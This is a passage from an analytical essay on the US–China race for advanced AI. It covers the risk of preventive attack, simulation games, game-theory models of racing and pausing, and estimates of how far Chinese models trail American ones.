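A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong later, even though the rival is not about to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A government may find a rival's new weapon deeply alarming and still decide that living with it is safer than going to war.

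*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, develops factors for judging when the race to AGI might tempt states into war. It covers attacks meant to secure AI's advantages as well as attacks meant to deny them to a rival, so the leading country could also be the attacker, for example if it feared it was about to lose its lead. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the same approach.

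Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarizes RAND's view as being that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling officials that AI could transform the world may help them prepare but may also persuade them that they have to attack. Most people's first instinct would be that it is crazy not to tell them, but Clark admits that the case for doing so is not ironclad.

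Uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a notice of the research published in Argentina. It could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to avert a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Rendall and colleagues suspect that for now most policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. But by then the attacker might have very little time left, and its leaders would be deciding in a panic.

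### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China could therefore slow American AI by blockading or invading the island, without attacking the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this might end the West's advantage in AI, and recommend building more chip factories at home. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

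American export controls may make China more tempted to attack Taiwan, because it has less to lose from the destruction of chip factories whose best products it cannot freely buy. But an attack would be a slow way to stop a nearly finished AI project, because American developers would keep the chips they already had. Closing the factories would therefore gain China little if its government expected superintelligence within months, but might gain it a great deal if the government expected a contest lasting many years. China also has reasons for wanting Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI, so it would be hard to say afterwards whether the race had caused the war.

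### Forty-three simulated races

Nobody has seen a country about to lose a race to superintelligence, but people have role-played the situation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. AI companies commissioned four of the sessions, and insurers commissioned two. Students, researchers and think tank staff played in most of the others. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI.

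Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represented about two years. In a turn, a team could take up to two actions of its own invention, such as proposing a treaty or hacking a rival. It also decided which AI research to fund, and could keep its choices secret. A facilitator worked out the results, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game was "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that built it had to roll again to find out whether it was safe.

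Theft was common in every game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. Players who had led throughout sometimes learned near the end that a rival had stolen their best work. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so there was no single winner. In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many, and the example they give as typical is a cyberattack by China and Tencent on Alphabet. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Katzke and Futerman cite these results as evidence that runners-up "regularly" enter direct military conflict, which suggests more armed conflict than the descriptions support.

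The attacks usually came late, when one side was about to deploy its system and no treaty protected the other side's independence. Players who were behind felt justified in attacking because they saw the leader's AI as a threat to their state's existence. Military force seldom mattered earlier, except over Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded the island and took over its chip factories, mainly to obtain compute. The invasions slowed American developers but did not stop them, and in some games China restarted the factories for its own use.

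Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and as more consistent, because American elections could overturn earlier agreements. They portrayed the companies as the least responsible. Company teams told governments how much safety mattered, then cut corners as the finish approached. Chinese companies worked so closely with their government that the two often acted as one team, while American companies were more likely to deceive theirs. After years of running the game, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western countries.

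The game results are not evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave. At least 34 of the 43 sessions took place in Europe or the United States, and the players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and Americans, many of whom were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They completed written records for only 17 games. They also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to show players how quickly things could change. A player who starts a war in the last few minutes of a workshop doesn't have to live with the consequences, so the game may exaggerate how readily a cornered government would attack.

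Games like this are better for finding out what could happen than for estimating how likely it is. They can show how a single theft might overturn a lead, how a treaty might collapse because nobody has worked out how to enforce it, and how people behave under some of the pressures of a race. In almost every game, the facilitator asked a team ready to deploy its most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, although many of the players already knew about the dangers and talking about them was often part of their role.

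## What formal models of a race show

In a formal model, every assumption must be written as an equation, so a reader can change one and see how the result changes. In a simulation game, by contrast, players bring assumptions about rivalry and danger that nobody writes down. Most researchers who model AI races look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be terrible for everyone. If each of two governments would race whatever the other did, both will race, even if both would prefer that neither did.

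### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later authors cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

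A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, but it can't always afford to be careful. If Δ is its lead in capability over the second team, then in equilibrium:

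winner's safety = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose two teams have enmity of 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. The leader chooses safety of 0.2 (0.1 ÷ 0.5), so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.1, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.1. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works 20 per cent of the time and each success is worth 0.5 to the second team, which also comes to 0.1. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking, but it would gain if the leader chose any higher level of safety. If the leader chose 0.3, for example, the second team could catch up with safety of 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2, compared with 0.15 if it lost.

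With a large lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can choose complete safety.

If the two teams hate each other, so that enmity is 1, the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent with the small lead and 60 per cent with the large one.

In this model, a bigger lead leaves more time for safety, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue, and treating China as an enemy makes AI more dangerous, as their critics argue. The winner's safety depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity. If a policy doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the winner's safety would stay at 0.2. Someone who cites the model in favour of export controls therefore has to estimate how much hostility the controls cause as well as how much they slow China down.

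The model does not support the idea that one particular state must lead. It does not distinguish teams by their form of government, so a Chinese lead in the model would make the winner just as careful as an American lead of the same size.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average danger when each team's capability is random. Suppose capability varies by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions, and the teams know each other's capabilities. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is then 42 per cent for two teams with an enmity of 1. It rises to 67 per cent with five teams, and falls to 23 per cent with two teams and half the enmity.

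Knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. If the two teams with enmity of 1 know only their own capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 42 to 33 per cent. If they don't even know their own, it falls to zero, because neither can be confident that cutting corners would change the result. Teams that know they are closely matched have the strongest reason to cut corners. Adding teams can even reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

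This result depends on the teams choosing their level of safety only once, after learning who is ahead, with no chance to respond to what the others do. It does not translate directly into an argument against letting inspectors into laboratories, because two governments that inspected each other every month could keep responding to what they found.

Some older models use evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best choice. The best known comes from a 2020 paper by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts. In their model, developers who ignore safety tend to win when powerful AI is close. Regulation helps only under some conditions. If the risks are small enough, society may be better off with the faster developers.

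### Three companies and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies whose AI improves over months or years. It covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer.

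Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a certain capability in use, and it builds up with every month of use. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every gain in capability. A company that paused would face no step hazard but would still face state hazard from its existing models. Safety research reduces both:

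danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been.

A slower company therefore spends longer exposed to each level of danger but reaches each level knowing more about safety. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge reduces the danger more than the longer exposure increases it. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add to the danger, and even companies acting together would have no reason to slow down.

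In one model, three companies race for two reasons. Each wants a commercial prize, which an early finisher is more likely to win. A company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning it, compared with one in three if all are level. Also, a disaster at any company would ruin all three, but each considers only its own losses. A racing company would accept a month of delay only if it removed 33 times as much danger as the three companies would require if they decided together. Most of that difference comes from the prize.

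Gan compares racing with a common rule that makes all three companies devote the same share of their compute to capability research:

| | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Common rule | 69 months | about 6 per cent |
| Common rule that delays AI by at most a year | 30 months | 47 per cent |

The chance of disaster falls further, to 4.1 per cent, if the common rule is combined with raising the share of compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The same increase without a limit on speed leaves the chance of disaster at 53.6 per cent, partly because the companies race harder as AI becomes safer. Voluntary audits that don't limit speed, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, would therefore not slow the race in this model.

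One company can't lower the risk much by itself. If it adopts the speed that all three would choose together, its rivals slow down only a little and the chance of disaster is still 57 per cent.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which had estimated them by judgement. Gan also assumed that racing companies would devote half their compute to capability research, and set the strength of the contest for the prize to produce that result. The model therefore calculates how much a common rule would help if a race were this dangerous, but provides no evidence that a real race would be. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of disaster instead, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8 per cent.

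The common rule also cuts capability research's share of compute from 50 per cent to 0.06 per cent, nearly halting it. Milder cuts make little difference because the companies keep adding chips. Halving capability research, for example, extends the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

In Gan's model, removing the contest for the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but only 39 per cent if each company is first made to take full account of the danger from its own research. The contest and the companies' failure to take full account of that danger reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to attribute a share of the danger to each. Gan therefore does not show that commercial competition causes nearly all of it.

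The biggest limitation for the argument about China is that one government could impose a common rule on all three companies, but nobody could do the same to the United States and China.

### When the rival is another country

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a country that is six months behind the leader. This follower improves partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. The 12-month figure is another judgement from the AI Futures Project, and it implies that 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from learning from the leader.

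A safety rule shared by the leading country's companies can fail when a foreign rival doesn't follow it. In the model, if those companies cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of their compute, the follower overtakes them in about 14 months. Some domestic rules even increase the danger. A ceiling on monthly risk raises the global chance of disaster from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. Advocates of racing have a good point here, since a rule that makes American AI safer could make the world more dangerous if China ignores it.

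But Gan's results don't support racing at full speed either. The leader can put 5 per cent of its compute into capability research and 25 per cent into safety and stay ahead. That lowers the global chance of disaster from 80 to 41 per cent. A one-year pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 per cent.

If both countries pause for a year, the chance of disaster is 27 per cent, hardly any better than if the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly by making a longer pause possible. With a two-year pause the chance is 7 per cent, and with a three-year pause it is 2.3 per cent.

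These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff period, for example because it uses its AI to protect the whole world. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of disaster instead of 7 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the winner being able to protect everyone, which is close to the decisive advantage that many critics doubt it would have.

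Each country would also be tempted to cheat. In Gan's main example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances without getting caught gets 3.2, and one that keeps its promise while the other races gets 0.6. Without inspections, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Inspections can change that. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with a payoff of 1. A 32 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating, because the average payoff from cheating is then about 2.5 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as from keeping the agreement. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and few presidents would accept that risk to their country's safety.

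Inspection also gets harder as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret project that starts later advances faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The longer the pause lasts, the sooner inspectors have to detect cheating and the more monitoring costs. In the main example, the agreement is no longer worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months.

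Gan finds several ways to make the agreement last longer. It can hold for 25.5 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research, and for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never sign. Even 31.8 months is much shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed for the United States and China. An agreement that also limited the building of new data centres should last longer, because growing compute shortens the time to respond, though Gan doesn't model such a limit.

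In this model, equal rivals find it harder to reach an agreement. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to work at the usual monitoring cost. Keeping chips and research secrets from China could therefore give inspectors more time and make a later agreement easier to enforce. However, China would have less reason to sign and let inspectors in if it expected to do badly in a race. If the leader expects to hold 55 per cent of the control after a race instead of half, the agreement lasts only 10.8 months.

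The figure of 18.9 months depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and an assumed 40 per cent chance of disaster if both countries race, so it is not a forecast. When Gan uses the 80 per cent from the takeoff model instead, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The higher risk makes an agreement more valuable, but before month 6.1 it also makes racing so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart its own programme, so its threat to restart isn't believable.

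### Why a worse disaster might not stop a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first circulated in December 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, two players already in a race would deploy AGI no matter how bad the possible disaster. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which they deploy it even though they expect a net loss. A worse disaster enlarges this region, because deployment then brings an expected net loss under more conditions, yet neither player gains a reason to stop.

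In a simplified example, a government thinks that the first AGI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it. The government values controlling a safe AGI at 100, coming second at 0 and a disaster at −*D*. Its expected payoff is 70 − 0.3*D* if it deploys first, and −0.3*D* if it waits and its rival deploys. Deploying first is better by 70 however large *D* is, because the disaster is equally likely either way.

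The result changes if waiting makes a disaster less likely, perhaps because the rival slows down too. If waiting lowers the chance from 30 to 20 per cent, the government's expected payoff from waiting is −0.2*D*. Deploying is then better only if *D* is less than 700, so the prospect of a large enough disaster stops the race.

Tan's result therefore depends on the assumptions that holding back would not make anyone safer and that second place is worth almost nothing. Tan suggests changing the players' incentives by making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI pay for the damage, or by sharing the winner's prize. Both would be hard to arrange between the United States and China, because no court could make either country pay and the loser would have to trust the winner to share.

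*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that two self-interested states might both agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model, each state either races or pauses. If a state wins, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent if it raced and zero if it paused. Pausing makes a state less likely to win but lowers the danger, so the severity of a disaster affects which choice is better.

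A state is willing to pause alongside its rival if the cost of a disaster, *C*, is high enough:

*C* ≥ *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *p* − 1

*C* is measured on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. *W* is how much better it is to win than to lose, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s* is the safety of a racing state, 0.85. *p* is the rival's chance of winning if both states pause, and *B* measures how much racing improves a state's chances against one that has paused.

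In one case, two evenly matched states are in a race where the winner gets everything and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires (*W* = 1, *B* = 1.5). If a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both race. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

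A lead makes a moratorium harder to reach but removes the need for the two states to trust each other. Suppose one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause. The state that is behind then agrees to pause only if a disaster would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. At that point, the leader would pause even if its rival raced. If a disaster would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it, as opponents of a pause fear China would.

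Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because fear of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, polls and the new government institutes that test AI. This is the weakest part of their argument, because most of the evidence comes from Western countries and public concern doesn't show how Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would weigh a disaster against losing the race. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in 2025. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

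Other assumptions in the model also favor a moratorium. The model assumes that a pause removes all the danger and that one of the states still goes on to build superintelligence safely. It also leaves out the problem of checking whether the other side has paused.

### When rivals can watch and respond

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two profit-seeking firms can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, and danger begins when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of it. The firms face one of three situations, depending on the danger:

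- If the danger is below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), they can't sustain pacing from a level start.
- If it is above that but no higher than (1 − *g*) × α, they may either race or pace themselves.
- If it is higher still, pacing remains an equilibrium but all-out racing does not.

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how quickly a firm's profits grow as its own technology improves, and β is how quickly they shrink as its rival's improves. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety moves at half of top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety moves at nine-tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger because the firms give up less by slowing to match it.

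A disaster ruins both firms in this model, as it does both players in Tan's. The leading firm can make a disaster less likely by slowing down, and its rival may also slow down once it has caught up, whereas in Tan's model the rival keeps racing anyway. A shared disaster is therefore not enough to make racing inevitable.

Tan makes a similar point about a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon. In that model, restraint can last if the harm from losing control would outweigh the benefit of coming first. Tan says the model's players decide whether to race before the race begins.

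In late 2026 the race has clearly begun, which favours Tan's model. But it is hard to believe that nothing the United States does would affect how dangerous AI becomes. If China gets even half of its progress by learning from American developers, an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese restraint would probably affect the Americans less, so Tan's model may describe China's position as the follower better than the United States' position as the leader.

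In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down loses its lead, so slowing AI may conflict with keeping America ahead. The follower continues at top speed until it catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. If safety is too far behind, the leader races permanently instead of waiting.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its latest models for a while can build up a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if rivals discover new models quickly. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger, but teams in their model could use that information only to decide how many corners to cut. Here, firms can also use it to respond when a rival breaks the truce. An agreement with regular inspections is much closer to this situation, so the older result is a poor argument against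 inspections.

Fudenberg and Koh also modeled trust between rival firms in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In this model, a firm that stops can never start again, and each firm may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can hurt when trust is moderate, because each firm may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop. Very fast monitoring solves this problem.

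American beliefs about China's intentions could therefore matter as much as the intentions themselves. If American officials wrongly concluded that China would never stop, they would race, and China would have good reason to race too.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote both models about firms, and suggest only in footnotes that they might apply to the United States and China. Applying them to countries is a big step, because a firm in these models loses only its future profits in a disaster. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to slow down, though it might also fear losing its independence more than a firm fears losing customers.

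### The models side by side

| Model | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams choose their safety once, and the first AI ends the race | A larger lead makes the winner safer, and more enmity makes it less safe |
| Gan, on companies | Three companies have no foreign rival, and safety research makes later AI less dangerous | A common rule cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to about 6 per cent |
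| Gan, on countries | The follower is six months behind, and compute keeps growing during a pause | An inspected pause can last about 19 months, or longer if monitoring is cheaper |
| Tan | The race is under way, second place is worth almost nothing and waiting makes nobody safer | Rivals race however bad the disaster would be |
| Roussel and colleagues | Racing brings a 15 per cent chance of disaster and pausing brings none | Both states may pause if they fear a disaster enough |
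| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time | Low danger leads to racing, and high danger makes pacing possible and rules out all-out racing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Stopping is permanent, and each firm may doubt that its rival is rational | Low trust ends in disaster, and high trust makes an endless race very unlikely |

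None of these models can establish how the United States and China would behave. That depends mostly on how each government ranks winning, losing and disaster, and the models use assumed rankings. How much the winner gains is also an assumption, so the results can't settle whether being first would be decisive. Nobody knows how to convert a real lead of seven months into Armstrong's 0.1 or 0.4.

The models also treat each country or company as a single decision-maker. A real president has to deal with rival companies, generals and the next election, and may not know what the country's own laboratories are doing. The follower cannot sabotage the leader's data centres or invade Taiwan in any of the models, although those are among the main reasons to fear a race.

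None of these models compares a democratic winner with an authoritarian one. Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader is not evidence about China. The equations would be the same whether the United States or China led.

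## How large the American lead is

Gan's model of two countries starts with the follower six months behind the leader. That is a reasonable figure for China in 2026, but published estimates run from a few weeks to about eight months, and some commentators think the gap has closed. They disagree mostly about what to measure. The estimates also date from different times, and one new model can change the gap overnight.

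### Months behind, months ahead and points

Analysts usually measure the American lead by taking China's best current model and working out how long ago the best American model was at the same level. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it on Epoch AI's index of AI capability. That score fell between those of two American models released on 5 February and 5 March, so by this measure China was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

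The forward-looking gap is the time between the release of America's best model and the release of the first Chinese model to match it. Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April with an estimated score of 161. If the overall Chinese trend continues, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos. If Moonshot keeps to its own faster trend, it would reach that score in December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos. The same Chinese model can be five months behind when the gap is measured backward and nine to 11 months behind when it is measured forward.

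The forward-looking gap matters more to the argument that a lead gives time for safety work, because it measures how long America has a new capability to itself. Most published figures are backward-looking because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast, and forecasts can be wrong.

A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day between Chinese releases, and it can shrink by months when a strong Chinese model comes out. Measurements taken in the week of a Chinese launch therefore show China at its closest.

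Some estimates give the lead as a difference in score, often a percentage, instead of a number of months. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead in 2026 at 2.7 per cent on a leaderboard of user preferences. On such leaderboards, people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the votes determine each model's rating.

The percentage gap between two ratings on Arena, a leaderboard based on votes, means very little. In July, Kimi K3 had a rating of 1,679 for front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) and Claude Fable 5 had 1,631, a gap of 48 points, or 2.9 per cent. Under the usual formula for these ratings, a 48-point gap means voters would prefer Kimi's work about 57 per cent of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, that prediction would stay the same, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.8 per cent.

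### Two models, seven tests

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its results show how the same two models can look close or far apart:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% |
| Research-level science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% |
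| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% |

On CAISI's full set of nine tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The first three rows alone suggest that DeepSeek had caught up with a model about two months old. DeepSeek's own report, which used tests that DeepSeek had chosen, gives the same impression.

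CAISI converts the results into a rating on which 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek had an even chance of solving a task, Opus would solve it about three times in four and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent of the time.

An American agency might have reasons to make Chinese models look bad, but CAISI took some sensible precautions. It committed to the tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one test to check that it was running the model properly. It also gave equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, though that choice was a judgement. Hacking and abstract reasoning are two of DeepSeek's weakest fields, and each counts for a fifth of the result despite being measured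 by a single test. The eight-month gap would matter little to a company that wanted help with mathematics.

### How the Epoch index works

Leading models master most tests within one to three years, after which the tests can no longer tell them apart. The Capabilities Index of Epoch AI gets round this by combining old and new tests on one scale. It assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, *C*, and that each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*:

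expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A test's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 145 should score 27 per cent and a model at 155 should score 73 per cent. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the available results, so a model doesn't have to take every test. GPT-5 is at 150 on this scale.

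A single number is convenient, but it doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. If a model is excellent at web design and poor at mathematics, the index puts it somewhere in the middle.

Epoch AI measures the gap on each day by taking the best Chinese model so far and finding the last time the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It ranged from four months to 14, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4.

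At the end of that period, China was further behind than the average. By late December, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the gap had grown to more than eight months. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models, scored 145.3, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.

Epoch AI (2026) published a lower figure for open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese models. It found that they were an average of four months behind between January and late May 2026. The lower figure may reflect a more generous method rather than China catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, the method counts an open model as having caught up if the older model is not significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the gap is six months.

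The scores differed by 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the usual American pace. The four-month figure is therefore weak evidence that China halved the American lead in a few months.

### The estimates side by side

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), published in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. It puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as an American model released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched one released almost seven months earlier.

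| Estimate | Period | Method | Gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, US and China | 2023 to 2025 | Index combining many tests, averaged over every day | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Leaves out every 2026 model |
| Epoch AI, open-weight | January to May 2026 | Same index, with statistical ties counted as catching up | 4 months | Depends heavily on how it treats ties |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Nine tests in five fields, including non-public ones | About 8 months | Some fields rest on a single test |
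| AISI, open-weight | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months | Covers only hacking |
| Stanford | 2026 | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 2.7 per cent | The percentage depends on an arbitrary scale |

The spring 2026 estimates of the American lead from CAISI and Epoch AI differ less than they appear to. The stricter rule raises the four-month estimate to six months, and the choice of tests could easily explain the remaining difference.

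Developers can train a model to do well on public tests. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do this more, since their models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests. If so, an index that relies on public tests understates the American lead. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation, because it did badly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests in CAISI's set that developers could not have practised on.

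American companies also have models that outsiders can't test. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public first got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on 9 June, so dating that capability by public release would put it 15 weeks too late. Chinese laboratories may hold models back too, but nobody outside them knows how good those models are.

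However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Differences in price complicate the comparison between American and Chinese models. One attempt at AISI's main simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts could be very useful on a task where success was partly luck, but they would be no use if DeepSeek got stuck at the same step every time. CAISI found a smaller price advantage when it compared DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

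### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was by far the largest open-weight model anyone had announced. It came third on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* cites a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Fedasiuk argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that the US led by six to eight months.

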